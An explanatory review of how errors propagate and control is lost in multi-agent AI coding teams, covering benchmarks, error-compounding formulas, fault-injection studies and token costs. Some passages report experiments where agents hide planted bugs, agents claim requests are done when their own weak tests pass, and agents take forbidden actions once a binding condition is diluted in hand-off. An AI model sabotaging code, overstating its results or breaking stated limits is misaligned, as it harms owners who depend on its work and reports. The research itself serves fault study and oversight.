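# How errors spread and control is lost when several AI agents write software together

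## What a multi-agent coding system is, and what it means to control one

A multi-agent coding system is a group of AI agents that write software together. Each agent is a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude) running in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as editing a file or running a test. Ordinary software carries out the action, and the model reads the result and chooses again. In a single-agent system, one agent does the whole task and keeps one continuous record of it. In a multi-agent system, or team, two or more agents share the task, and each keeps its own record.

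By 2023 researchers were building such teams, often giving the agents job titles from a software company. The idea came naturally, because groups of people have long written large programs together. But teams of agents have two problems that a single agent mostly avoids. One agent can build on another's mistake, and the person in charge has to follow several records instead of one.

### How one agent works

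Suppose a shop owner asks a coding agent to build a small web shop with a catalogue, a basket and a checkout page. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes what happens next in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program around the model, called the harness, combines standing instructions, a list of the tools the model may call, a description of the folder it is working in, and the owner's request into one text. The model reads this text and produces either a final message or a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If it produces a tool call, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the end of the text and sends the longer text back to the model. This can repeat hundreds of times before the model produces a message with no tool call and control returns to the owner.

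That text is the agent's context, and it contains all the information the model has to work from. Its maximum length is measured in tokens, units of about four characters of English, and the limit covers both what the model reads and what it writes. When a Codex conversation passes a set length, the harness replaces it with a shorter version, a step Bolin calls compaction. So on a long job, even a single agent's continuous record is partly a summary, which can leave things out. This means information can be lost within one agent as well as between agents, which is the usual complaint about teams.

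### The code they share

The shop's code lives in a repository, a folder of files with the history of every change to them. A patch is a list of lines to add and remove. A programmer who wants a patch in the shared version opens a pull request, a proposal that others can inspect before accepting it. If two patches start from the same version and change the same lines differently, the merging software cannot choose between them and reports a merge conflict, which somebody has to settle.

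A test suite is a collection of small programs that run the code and check the results, for example that two mugs at 8 euros each give a basket total of 16 euros. Tests are needed because merge tools compare lines of text and ignore what the code does, so two patches can merge without conflict and still break the shop. Integration therefore requires more than merging, because it means combining separately written code into one version that runs and passes its tests.

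### From one agent to a team

Four agents could also build the shop together. A planner reads the request and writes a specification, which states what the code must do and defines the interfaces between its parts. One coder builds the catalogue and basket, another builds the checkout, and a tester writes and runs the tests. All four may be copies of the same model, but they are separate agents because each has its own context. The checkout coder has only the parts of the basket coder's work that arrive in a hand-off, which is a plan, message, file or patch that one agent passes to another to build on.

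Suppose the specification says that the basket sends a "total" to the checkout but doesn't give the unit. The basket coder writes code that sends 1600, in cents. The checkout coder writes a page that treats the number as euros, so it charges the customer €1,600 instead of €16. Neither coder's files look wrong on their own, and a tester working from the same specification may well write a test that also leaves out the unit. This is error propagation, in which one agent's mistake becomes part of another agent's input and leads that agent to make a mistake too.

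How far a mistake spreads depends partly on the team structure, meaning who may assign work to, speak to and overrule whom. The simplest structure is a pipeline, in which the designer fixes the order of roles in advance and each agent hands its product to the next. *Long Live the Librarian!* (2026) contrasts pipelines with systems in which a central agent chooses which agent runs next at each step. This central agent is the lead agent, and the agents that receive bounded jobs from it and report back are its subagents. If the planner led the web shop team, it could read the checkout coder's report and order a correction before the tester started, but its own misreadings would reach every agent. The coordinator can also be a person. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) describes a single human engineer coordinating four agents, which handle product analysis, specification, core development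 and the remaining development.

In a team of equal peers with no lead, the two coders would work side by side in the repository and settle the meaning of "total" between themselves, without consulting a planner. But *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (2026) points out that teams coordinating through language frequently run into conflicts when several agents change the code at once.

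A system can also avoid most of the coordination by having several agents attempt the whole task independently and a selector pick one result. Martinez and Franch (2026), in *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards*, describe a system called TRAE that took patches from three different models and used a fourth model to choose among them. In May 2025 it solved 70.4% of a set of 500 real programming tasks. No attempt builds on another, so a mistake in one affects the result only if the selector picks that attempt. Du, Qian and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Software Development through Cross-Team Collaboration*, mixed independent work with coordination. In their system, whole teams work on the same project in parallel, pause after the important phases, discard the weakest results and merge the rest. Merging lets one team's good idea repair another's bad one, but it requires more communication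 and, as Du and colleagues acknowledge, may let in noise from the weaker teams.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists six recurring structures for multi-agent systems and notes that production systems typically combine two or three.

### Why teams looked promising

In 2023 and 2024, the main argument for using teams of agents was that the models of the time had weaknesses a team could help with. Jin, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *From LLMs to LLM-based Agents for Software Engineering*, name limited context as a major obstacle to work on large codebases. Splitting up the work eases this problem, because an agent that builds only the checkout has less to read. Du and colleagues attribute some of the models' errors to a lack of cross-examination, which a second agent can provide. Models also seemed to perform better when given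 a narrow role.

*ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) put all of this into one system. It divides a project into design, coding and testing, and divides those phases into five smaller jobs. For each job, two agents hold a conversation in which one gives instructions and the other proposes solutions, until two revisions leave the code unchanged or the pair reaches ten rounds. Only the solution goes on to the next phase, which keeps the contexts short. The agent proposing solutions also asks for missing details, such as the exact name of a software library, before it answers. When Qian and colleagues removed this step, every score fell.

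In *MetaGPT*, Hong, Zhuge and colleagues (2023) compare conversation between agents to the game of Chinese whispers, so their agents exchange documents in set formats instead. A product manager writes the requirements, an architect turns them into file lists and interface definitions, a project manager assigns the tasks, an engineer writes the code and a quality engineer writes tests. The documents go into a shared pool, and each agent takes only the kinds its role needs. In early versions the review step missed errors, so Hong and colleagues had the engineer run its code against tests and try again, up to three times. That raised the share of short programming problems solved at the first attempt by 4.2 and 5.4 percentage points on two benchmarks.

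In the published results, teams of agents easily beat single agents. With ChatGPT-3.5 as the model, 88% of ChatDev's programs ran, against 36% for GPT-Engineer, a single agent. ChatDev also used more tokens per program (about 23,000 against 7,000) and more time (148 seconds against 16). But GPT-Engineer produced its program in one step, while ChatDev's agents could review, test and revise, so the comparison mixes the effect of having several agents with the effect of having several tries. Comparisons between the two teams conflict. Hong and colleagues score MetaGPT at 3.75 out of 4 for running software and ChatDev at 2.25, while Qian and colleagues find that only 41% of MetaGPT's programs run. Each group's system won on that group's own tasks and measures, so neither ranking deserves much weight.

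Qian and colleagues kept ChatDev's agents but deleted the role descriptions from the agents' instructions, and the share of programs that ran fell from 88% to 58%. Much of the benefit therefore seems to have come from instructions such as "prefer a graphical interface" or "review carefully for bugs", which a single agent could also receive.

Later work also showed a drawback of fixing the procedure in advance. *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (2026) reran MetaGPT's original code and reports that when the right way to divide a task becomes clear only during the work, the initial plan is systematically wrong and the procedure has no way to revise it. Models have improved greatly since 2023, and newer comparisons often find that teams do worse than a single agent, but much of the field's vocabulary still comes from these two designs.

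### How a benchmark grades a patch

Those newer comparisons often use SWE-bench or a test in the same format. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) contains 2,294 tasks from twelve popular Python repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Each task is based on an issue (a user's bug report or feature request) that a human programmer had already resolved with a pull request. The system under test receives the issue text and the repository as it was before the fix, and returns a patch.

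The grader applies the patch and runs two sets of tests, both hidden from the system. The first set failed before the human fix and passed after it, so it checks whether the patch solves the problem. The second set passed both before and after the human fix, and checks that the patch has not broken something else. If the issue were that the shop's basket ignored discount codes, a patch that made the codes work but broke the delivery charge would fail. The attempt fails if any test fails, and *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) notes that a partial fix counts the same as no valid patch.

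In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. By early 2026 the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that engineers had checked by hand, was 80.9%, but the test was becoming less useful. OpenAI audited 138 of the tasks that one of its models had not solved consistently, and its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of them had serious flaws, such as tests that required a function name that wasn't in the issue. Leading models could also reproduce some of the human fixes from memory. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a successor, but in July 2026 it estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken too.

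A patch can also pass its tests and still be wrong. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) generated extra tests and found that 29.6% of passing patches behaved differently from the human fix. Those patches aren't necessarily wrong, but the differences show that the original tests left some behavior unchecked.

Teams are also hard to judge on SWE-bench because the average human fix changes about 33 lines in fewer than two files, which leaves four agents little to divide. Martinez and Franch classified 80 systems from the public leaderboards, ranging from fixed procedures without any agent to teams that organise themselves. They found no design consistently on top, but the systems used different models, so the rankings cannot isolate the effect of the team. Newer tasks are larger. The median reference solution in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) changes 471 lines,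 and the grader gives partial credit but still enforces the requirements a patch must meet for a maintainer to accept it. Claude Opus 5.5 leads that benchmark with 67.3%.

All these benchmarks grade the finished patch. A team of agents could pass every test even if its owner did not know why the checkout works as it does, or how to change it halfway through the job.

### What it means to control a team

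Writers on agents use "control" and related words loosely, to describe different abilities. Qian and colleagues list as an advantage of ChatDev that a person can examine the intermediate solutions and find problems. *Loosely-Structured Software* (2026) argues that engineers can design, govern, test and evolve a team of agents as they would other software, even though the agents may form groups as they work and negotiate their interfaces in ordinary language. The working definition of controllability here is how far a person or lead agent can steer the system, trace what it did, and stop or reverse it.

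Steering means changing what the agents are doing while they work. This is fairly simple with one agent. When a Codex user changes the permissions mid-conversation, the harness adds the new rules to the context, and the model has them at its next step. In the web shop, suppose the owner decides halfway through that prices must include tax. The message reaches the planner, but it must also reach both coders and the tester, and any code that follows the old rule has to change.

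Tracing means finding out which agent did what, and on what information. A single agent's record holds the request, the decision and the edit in order. To explain the 1600-euro mugs, the owner of the team-built shop has to combine four records, and the cause is a word missing from a document that three agents read. ChatDev passes on only solutions, which makes tracing harder for the agents themselves, because the tester receives the checkout code without the discussion that produced it.

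Stopping means halting the agents before they do more, and reversing means restoring an earlier state. The repository keeps old versions, so undoing one patch is easy until other agents have built on it. A repository cannot undo a card payment or an email to a customer, so limits on such actions must be set beforehand. Codex's harness gives the model a list of folders it may write to and rules on when to ask the user before running a command. Bolin adds that the sandbox, the restricted area in which commands run, covers only Codex's own command tool, and that tools from other suppliers must provide their own safeguards.

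A system can be strong in one of these abilities and weak in another. MetaGPT's documents make its work easy to trace, but its fixed procedure is hard to steer once the plan proves wrong. Independent attempts are easy to reverse before the selected patch is merged, because the owner can discard them.

Controllability in this sense is a much narrower question than whether humans could lose control of AI altogether, which concerns systems that might resist correction or pursue their own aims. The web shop's owner can lose control of the project even if all four agents have no such aims and follow their instructions exactly. The owner can still end up with a checkout that overcharges, no clear explanation of why, and a week of later patches that depend on the faulty code.

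## Estimating how mistakes compound from one agent to the next

In the web shop, one missing word in the specification made the checkout charge a hundred times too much. How often such errors occur depends on how often a team's agents make new mistakes and how often they fix old ones. Simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate, and experiments show where that estimate is wrong.

### A calculation with and without repair

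Suppose a job takes n steps, where a step can be a hand-off to another agent or one agent's next edit. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, and no later step repairs an earlier mistake, the whole job succeeds with probability pⁿ. At p = 0.95, a ten-step job succeeds about 60% of the time and a twenty-step job about 36%.

Real teams do repair some mistakes. Let f be the chance that a step introduces a fresh error into correct work, and c the chance that a step corrects an error it inherited. If eₖ is the chance that the work is wrong after step k, then

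eₖ = (1 − c)·eₖ₋₁ + f·(1 − eₖ₋₁)

The first term covers work that was already wrong and stayed wrong, and the second covers work that was right until this step. Over many steps, the chance of error settles at f/(f + c). With f = 0.05 and c = 0, this reduces to the pⁿ calculation, and the chance of error climbs towards 100%. If c rises to 0.5 and f stays the same, the chance of error levels off at about 9%.

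| Chance of repair per step (c) | Wrong after 5 steps | After 10 | After 20 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| 0.025 | 22% | 36% | 53% | 67% |
| 0.2 | 15% | 19% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 9% | 9% | 9% | 9% |

These figures are illustrative and rest on strong assumptions. The formula treats the work as either right or wrong, although a program can contain several mistakes at once. It keeps f and c the same at every step, so it ignores the possibility that an old error makes new ones more likely or becomes harder to find. It also assumes that an agent's chance of catching an error doesn't depend on whether the previous agent missed it.

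A fresh-error rate of 5% is at least plausible. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) examined the claims that coding agents make as they work. Depending on the model, 4.8% to 8.1% of claims about what the task required were wrong. Two other types of claim were wrong 13.5% and 14.7% of the time. The agents usually named the right functions and files but misunderstood how that code behaved. These percentages are only a rough guide to f, because a step may rest on several claims and a false claim doesn't always damage the code.

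### One agent compounds errors too

A single agent also builds on its own earlier work. If it decides early that prices are in euros, that decision stays in its context and in the code, and later edits will follow it.

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) measured how mistakes compound in real code. They turned the histories of 140 open-source projects into 280 chains of 20 requests and gave the chains to ten models. Each request started from the code left by the previous one. Hidden tests graded the code after every request, but the agent never learned the results.

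The models completed about 95% of individual requests, but they finished only 51% of the chains with all the code working, and only 39% without any mistakes along the way. The pⁿ formula predicts 36% for flawless runs, which is close to the observed 39%. The small difference between 39% and 51% comes from repair. With f = 0.05, a repair chance of only about 3.5% per step would produce the same 51%.

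The agents rarely repaired mistakes because they declared a request done once their own tests passed, even if those tests missed the mistake. Depending on the model, later work fixed only 14% to 33% of the tests that failed. When Cuadron and Gupta asked models to judge whether a finished implementation was correct, the models were right 53% of the time, hardly better than a coin flip.

The results also contradict the assumption of a constant f. Claude Opus 5 completed 95.8% of requests when no earlier request in the chain had failed, 86.0% after two failures and 61.1% after three or more. Part of the drop occurs because difficult chains collect more failures. But inherited mistakes also cause failures, since models failed the same request 9 to 19 percentage points more often when they started from broken code than from the human developers' code. Agent-written code that had passed the tests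 was nearly as good a base for the next request as human code.

Each request in this experiment started a new conversation, so the agent's only record of earlier work was the repository. The chains therefore fall between a single agent with a continuous record and a pipeline of identical agents that hand over only code. An agent with access to its earlier reasoning might do better, or it might stick with its first mistake.

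### What a hand-off adds

When one agent hands work to another, the receiver usually gets the sender's conclusion without the evidence behind it, and tends to treat the conclusion as fact. Singh and Pawar (2026) studied this in *The Hallucination Snowball* by planting 346 wrong figures in the first agent's output in a four-agent pipeline that writes financial reports. In one example, the analyst agent turns a false cost figure into a percentage increase, and the writer agent turns that into a sentence about rising costs. The reviewer agent, which has no source documents, approves it as sound reasoning.

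An automatic check against the true figures caught 75.4% of the planted errors after the first agent, 51.7% after the second and 10.7% after the third, so c in the formula falls as an error passes from agent to agent. All three checks together caught only 76.9%, which means the later checks mostly caught errors that the first had already caught. Multiplying the miss rates, as if the checks were independent, predicts that 10.6% of the errors survive to the end, but 16.2% did. Singh and Pawar attribute the gap to numbers that changed format along the way. Errors may be easier to catch in software than in financial prose, because someone can still run the program at the end, but a wrong assumption in code also gets harder to recognise once several functions depend on it.

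A hand-off can also mention a requirement without making clear that it is binding. For example, "the total must include tax" could reach the checkout coder as "consider tax". In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents office tasks with a condition that blocked an action, such as a missing security approval for sending a document. A reviewing agent identified the condition correctly every time. After a simulated series of summaries, 97.2% of the hand-offs no longer presented it as binding, and the next agent chose the forbidden action in 31.9% of cases. In a separate test with weakened hand-offs, restoring the full statement cut forbidden actions from 85.2% to zero. The receiving agent had instructions to treat the hand-off as authoritative, which probably made it more likely to comply than a cautious agent would be.

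Sometimes the sending agent has not yet worked out the information the receiving agent needs. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) studied how agents pass on rules they had to discover for themselves, and all six models tested lost something at the hand-off.

The damage also depends on how many agents read the mistake. Suppose four coders each have an independent 5% chance of misreading their own part of a specification. At least one of them will make a mistake in about 19% of projects, but usually only one will. If instead the interface they all share has a 5% chance of being wrong, fewer projects are affected, but all four parts of an affected project need changing. The parts may also be consistent with one another, which makes the error harder to notice.

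Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, measured how an error's spread depends on where it starts, using two systems where a lead agent directs several workers. They planted a false claim and counted an agent as infected if its output relied on that claim. When the error started with the lead agent, the infection rate reached 100% in both systems. When it started with a worker, the rate was 15.9% in one system and 9.7% in the other.

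### Agents that share a model share its mistakes

A second agent is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the first. If two reviewers each miss half of all errors, and miss them independently, a quarter get past both. If they miss the same half, the second reviewer catches nothing new. Teams often run every role on the same model, so the tester may misread an ambiguous sentence the same way the coder did.

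*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) separates two kinds of error in answers to questions that ask for a rough numerical estimate. When one model answers the same question twice, the random parts of the two errors are almost unrelated, so averaging the answers reduces them. But both answers also share an error specific to that question, which averaging more answers from the same model does not remove.

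Using different models helps less than one might hope. In the same experiment, the average errors of different models also correlated strongly (0.60 to 0.69 on the measures least affected by extreme values, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical in pattern). *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when several models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4% of the questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to agree more when they are wrong, so better models may not solve the problem.

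The chains of coding requests show a pattern similar to the one for estimates and legal questions. On the first attempt, all ten models completed 16% of the chains and all ten failed another 16%. Cuadron and Gupta calculate that if the failures were independent, the expected number of chains that all ten failed would be less than one. Replacing the model therefore often doesn't get the job done. The shared failures don't prove that the models shared misconceptions, because some chains may simply have been hard.

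### What happens when researchers plant errors

Natural errors are hard to trace because nobody records when they begin. Researchers therefore plant errors in a team of agents and compare its results with those of the same team without the planted errors.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, introduced errors into six multi-agent systems across four kinds of task, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. They either rewrote an agent's role so that it made subtle mistakes, or intercepted its messages and corrupted a fifth of the lines. Only one agent was faulty at a time, and the others were not told.

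Across all tasks, pipelines lost an average of 23.7 points out of 100, teams of equal peers 10.5, and systems with a higher-level agent 5.5. Losses were largest in programming, averaging 22.6 points on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. Errors that left the code runnable but wrong did more damage than syntax errors. One team, which ran its code through a compiler, lost less than a point to syntax errors but 35 points to errors in runnable code. Comments could also mislead the agents. One system spotted a bug in uncommented code but accepted the same code when a comment claimed that the bug had been corrected.

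A single agent did even worse. With GPT-3.5, its programming score fell from 58.4 to 3.9 or 15.2, depending on the method, while the teams' average fell from 64.7 to 44.9 or 39.2. But this comparison favors teams, because the rest of each team remained without faults, while the single agent worked alone.

Pipelines may be weak more because they lack a repair step than because of their shape. In *Smarter Saboteurs, Better Fixers*, McAllister, Abdidizaji and colleagues (2026) built a pipeline modelled on MetaGPT and told its engineer agent to hide bugs in the code. With a 27-billion-parameter version of the Qwen 3.5 model, the share of HumanEval problems solved fell by 53.7 percentage points. When they let a tester send its report to an additional agent that could edit the code, the loss shrank to 0.6 points. Every role ran on the same model, which might suggest that mistakes shared between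 agents don't matter much.

In the runs with simplified instructions, however, adding the repair stage changed the score of an unsabotaged team by at most 1.2 points. The largest version of Gemma 3, for example, solved 84.2% of the problems without the repair stage and 83.5% with it. The stage removed most of the deliberate bugs but almost none of the model's own failures. A model can recognise a bug that it was told to plant, but it may not recognise an unintentional mistake. Experiments with planted errors can therefore overestimate c for a team's ordinary mistakes.

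Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, inserted faults into the agents' messages without altering the agents themselves. They carried out more than 29,000 runs on 100 tasks, some of them from SWE-bench. Under these faults, a "flat" team still succeeded in 53.0% of runs, compared with 3.3% for a pipeline and 3.2% for a team with a supervisor. This seems to contradict Huang and colleagues, who found that systems with a higher-level agent were the most resilient.

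The flat team did better because it was a pipeline with one extra connection, which carried the worker's unaltered evidence straight to the agent that made the final decision. Nearly all of its advantage came when faults occurred at the last hand-off, which that connection bypassed. The higher-level agents in Huang and colleagues' experiment also had a second source, because they saw several agents' answers to the same question. In both cases, the team recovered when the deciding agent could still get the correct information by another route, and the organisation chart alone doesn't reliably show whether such a route exists.

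Missing content was the hardest fault to notice. Among failures with complete records, 76.2% of those caused by incomplete messages gave no immediate sign of trouble, compared with 26.3% of those caused by corrupted content. On the SWE-bench tasks, incomplete messages made the flat team fail in every run, while corrupted messages made it fail in 3.1% of runs. The grading could require the delivered evidence to support the answer, so in some of these failures the answer may have been correct but not fully supported.

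Xie and colleagues followed a planted error from one round of messages to the next in six widely used frameworks. The error was a plausible but outdated notice about moving a data source, placed in the first agent's standing instructions, so the agents had little reason to doubt it. In five of the six frameworks it eventually reached every agent, even where some agents had reviewing roles. Their mathematical model resembles the repair formula, except that an agent's chance of adopting the error depends on how many of its contacts already have. When they fitted the model to four team structures, the estimated chance that an agent would drop the error after adopting it was between 0 and 0.025 per round.

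Strong checks can produce a very different result. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) reports that the checks in one system stopped 64 of 65 planted defects, but the reviewing model that caught the most defects also rejected the most sound changes. Because repair rates differ this much, it is unwise to borrow a value of c from another team. An owner who wants to use the formula has to measure c on their own team, preferably using mistakes its agents made naturally.

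### Estimating the risk of each exchange

Some researchers have replaced the single values of f and c with measurements for each agent or exchange. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) compare how each agent responds to a normal input and to a damaged one, then combine these local responses along the connections between agents. Across six team structures, their predictions of how strongly a planted error would affect the final output had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the actual effects, against 0.47 for a simpler statistical model. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the method ranked the cases perfectly. The tasks involved answering questions, so it is unknown whether the method works as well for code.

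*Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, October 2026) presents Interaction-Effect Propagation, a method that estimates, after a run has finished, how likely each agent's output is to be wrong. An agent that receives a wrong message may notice and correct it, and an agent that receives a correct message may spoil it. Some earlier methods instead assume that a riskier sender can only make the receiver riskier.

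The method therefore learns two effects for every exchange, one for the case in which the sender was right and one for the case in which it was wrong. It works with log-odds, a scale on which separate effects can be added together. On this scale 0 stands for a 50% risk and −2 for about 12%. The calculation starts with a score for the receiver, based on signs of uncertainty in its own output. It then adds the two effects, each weighted by the estimated chance that its case applies:

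receiver's score = own score + (1 − r) × effect if sender is right + r × effect if sender is wrong

Here r is the sender's estimated risk of error. With several senders, the method adds one such adjustment for each, then converts the total back into a probability. It uses that probability as r when this agent sends something on.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the checkout coder's own score is −2, a correct message from the planner would change it by −0.5, and a wrong one by +1.5. If the planner's risk is 10%, the total is −2.3 and the coder's risk is 9%. If the planner's risk is 60%, the total is −1.3 and the coder's risk rises to 21%. If the exchange had shown the coder questioning the specification and fixing it, the effect of a wrong message could be negative. This corresponds to repair in the simple formula, but the value now depends on what the two agents wrote.

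Ganguly and colleagues trained the method on finished runs in which they knew whether each agent's answer was right. They tested three teams of four agents: a pipeline, a team in which each agent saw all earlier outputs, and a team in which a final agent summarised the answers of independent specialists. The tasks were school mathematics, medical questions and questions based on web text, and the models were small versions of Qwen3.

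They scored the estimates by the chance that a wrong final answer gets a higher risk than a right one, so guessing scores 0.5. Including the exchanges improved this score by about 0.05 on average over a method that read only the receiver's output, and gave a higher score in 46 of 54 comparisons on the mathematics and medical questions. In medical pipelines where the sender's answer was correct, it also separated receivers that stayed right from those that went wrong, with scores between 0.68 and 0.88 depending on model size.

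Carrying the risk along the whole pipeline, instead of looking only one agent back, raised the average score from 0.631 to 0.655. The gain was consistent, but the method is still a fairly weak predictor, and an older method did better in some tests with the largest model. The learned effects are statistical associations, so they don't prove that a particular message caused a mistake. The method can score an exchange only after the receiver has produced its output, so it can't prevent that agent's error, but it could help an owner decide which finished runs to repeat or inspect.

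## Measuring what coordination costs

Messages between agents use tokens and take time even when they are all correct. The final bill combines this overhead with the cost of writing the code, so an owner has to measure the overhead separately to know how large it is.

### What to count

The natural baseline for measuring coordination overhead is one agent doing the same job. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) reports overheads of 58% to 515% relative to a single agent for four team structures. The agents in the structure with 58% overhead sent each other no messages, and the structure with 515% had a lower message density than two structures with less overhead. An owner therefore needs to count tokens, elapsed time, file reads and writes, and repeated work as well as messages.

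Tokens come at different prices. A model pays full price for new input and much less for text it has already processed, because the provider keeps that text in a cache. Output is the most expensive. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, combine them into one number, with weights close to the prices of Claude Opus 4.8:

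cost = new input + text written to the cache + 0.1 × re-read text + 5 × output

Re-read tokens are cheap individually, but agents use many of them because the model receives the whole context again at every step. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined single agents working on SWE-bench Verified. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, re-read text made up the largest share of both tokens and cost in every phase of the work.

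A message adds to the cost even after it is written, because the recipient re-reads it at every later step. Suppose the web shop's basket coder sends a 500-token message to the checkout coder, which has 30 steps left. By the formula, writing the message costs 2,500 units, reading it once costs 500, and re-reading it over the 30 steps adds 1,500. The total is 4,500 units, not counting the sender's own re-reading.

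In *Tokenomics*, Salim, Latendresse and colleagues (2026) ran ChatDev with GPT-5 on 30 programming tasks. On average, code review used 59.4% of the tokens, while writing the first version used 8.6%. Input made up 53.9% of all tokens, which they take as evidence of a "communication tax", the tokens used when agents pass the same code back and forth. But most of the tokens used by the single agents that Bai and colleagues studied were also input, so a high share of input alone doesn't show that a team is wasteful.

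Elapsed time should be measured separately from total agent time. If two coders work in parallel for 20 and 30 minutes and merging takes 10, the owner waits 40 minutes but pays for 60. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) compared their own agent team, in which a coordinator passes work to specialists, with MetaGPT on five web applications. Their team made fewer agent calls (10 against 15) and completed more of the required functions, but it used four times as many tokens and took 136 seconds instead of 24. Parallel work may not save time. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) found that runs with subagents took about as long as single-agent runs and cost about three times as much.

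Agents can also coordinate without messages, by writing a decision into a file that others read, so the count should include file reads and writes, as well as work that one agent does and another replaces. Mediratta and colleagues tracked each added line of code through hand-offs between two agents. When the agents' requirements clashed, 79% of the first agent's lines survived, and the second agent overwrote the first one's work in 23% of hand-offs. When the requirements only had to share an interface, the figures were 95% and 5%. Giving agents the edit history made the overwriting worse, because they often mistook the earlier edits for failed attempts at their own job and replaced them. A single agent also repeats its own work. Bai and colleagues found that the most expensive runs on a task had more repeated views and edits of the same files, so an owner should subtract that kind of repetition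 before attributing the rest to coordination.

### Pairs of agents and actual messages

The usual argument against large teams starts by counting pairs. Each of n agents can talk to n − 1 others, but multiplying n by n − 1 counts every pair twice, so there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Four agents form 6 pairs, eight form 28 and sixteen form 120. Doubling a large team roughly quadruples the number of pairs.

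In *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks (1975) applied this formula to human programmers. It holds only if each part of the job must be coordinated separately with every other part, a condition people often leave out. Brooks also counted the work of training, which grows only in proportion to the number of workers, because each newcomer has to learn the goals and the plan. The equivalent for agents is loading the specification into every new context.

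Real traffic can be higher or lower than the formula's result. Wu and colleagues point out that the formula gives the number of possible relationships. A pair may exchange fifty messages or none. If all messages go through a lead agent, only n − 1 pairs need to talk. A shared file or a single message broadcast to the whole team can replace many separate messages.

Wu and colleagues also varied the size of a team from one agent to 32. The total number of tokens, which the owner pays for, was lowest with one agent and kept rising as the team grew. Tokens per agent were lowest at around eight agents, but that doesn't make eight the best team size. The average per agent falls whenever the total grows more slowly than the team, and it doesn't measure whether the software got any better.

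### An experiment that records messages and files

The most detailed measurements come from Destefanis and Aste (2026), in *When Agents Coordinate*. They collected 1,902 graded runs of Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and turned the log of each run into a network. The points are agents and files. Messages link one agent to another, writes link an agent to a file, and reads link a file to an agent. Each link has a time, a size and an estimate of the tokens it used.

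Including files in the network lets us compare two ways of telling the team something. If the web shop's planner writes "totals are in cents" into a shared file, the network shows one write and three reads. If the planner tells the other agents one at a time, it shows three messages. The network does not show when agents read or write files through shell commands.

The teams worked on two kinds of Python task. In the first, Destefanis and Aste split the specification of an order-processing function into four parts: the format of the result, the rules for a valid order, the discounts and the sorting. No member of a team had the whole specification or knew who held which part. The second task was a four-step chain that summarises transactions, in which each agent owned one or more consecutive steps. Each agent knew what its own steps had to do and which step came just before them, but the team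 had to agree on the interfaces and decide who would assemble the result. Longer chains of eight and sixteen steps gave larger teams enough to do.

Destefanis and Aste varied the team size (one, two, four or eight agents, and sixteen on the longest chain) and whether the instructions named one agent as coordinator. They forbade, allowed or required shared files for coordination. They also gave the agents in a team separate, overlapping or contradictory information. In a contradictory case, two agents might have different rules on whether an order for zero items is valid. The tests enforced one of the two rules, and the agents were not told which. Destefanis and Aste ran most settings ten times, and a run passed only if the code passed every test.

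### How the traffic grew

On the divided specification, with no coordinator, no contradictions and files allowed, traffic grew as follows:

| Agents | Possible pairs | Messages per run | Messages per pair | File writes per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 6 | 28.5 | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| 8 | 28 | 71.3 | 2.5 | 6.9 |

The number of messages rose steeply as the team grew, but more slowly than the number of pairs of agents. A growth exponent of 1 means that doubling the team doubles the messages, and an exponent of 2 means that it quadruples them. The exponent was 1.92 on the chain, which is close to quadratic growth. On the divided specification, it was 1.76 in one collection of runs and 2.44 in another with identical settings.

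Destefanis and Aste argue that most of this growth comes from agents messaging each other for the first time. In one collection on the divided specification, 90% of the sender–receiver pairs a team ever used had appeared within the first fifth of the messaging period. In the other, eight-agent teams took about three fifths of the period to reach 90%. After that, the agents kept messaging a smaller group.

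The evidence for this claim is the timing of the messages, since the network does not record their content. The claim also fits the chain better than the divided specification. In an eight-agent team, the average agent had repeated contact (at least two messages in the same direction) with 3.0 of its seven colleagues on the chain and 5.5 on the divided specification. When every agent holds a piece of the same specification, most pairs keep communicating after the first message.

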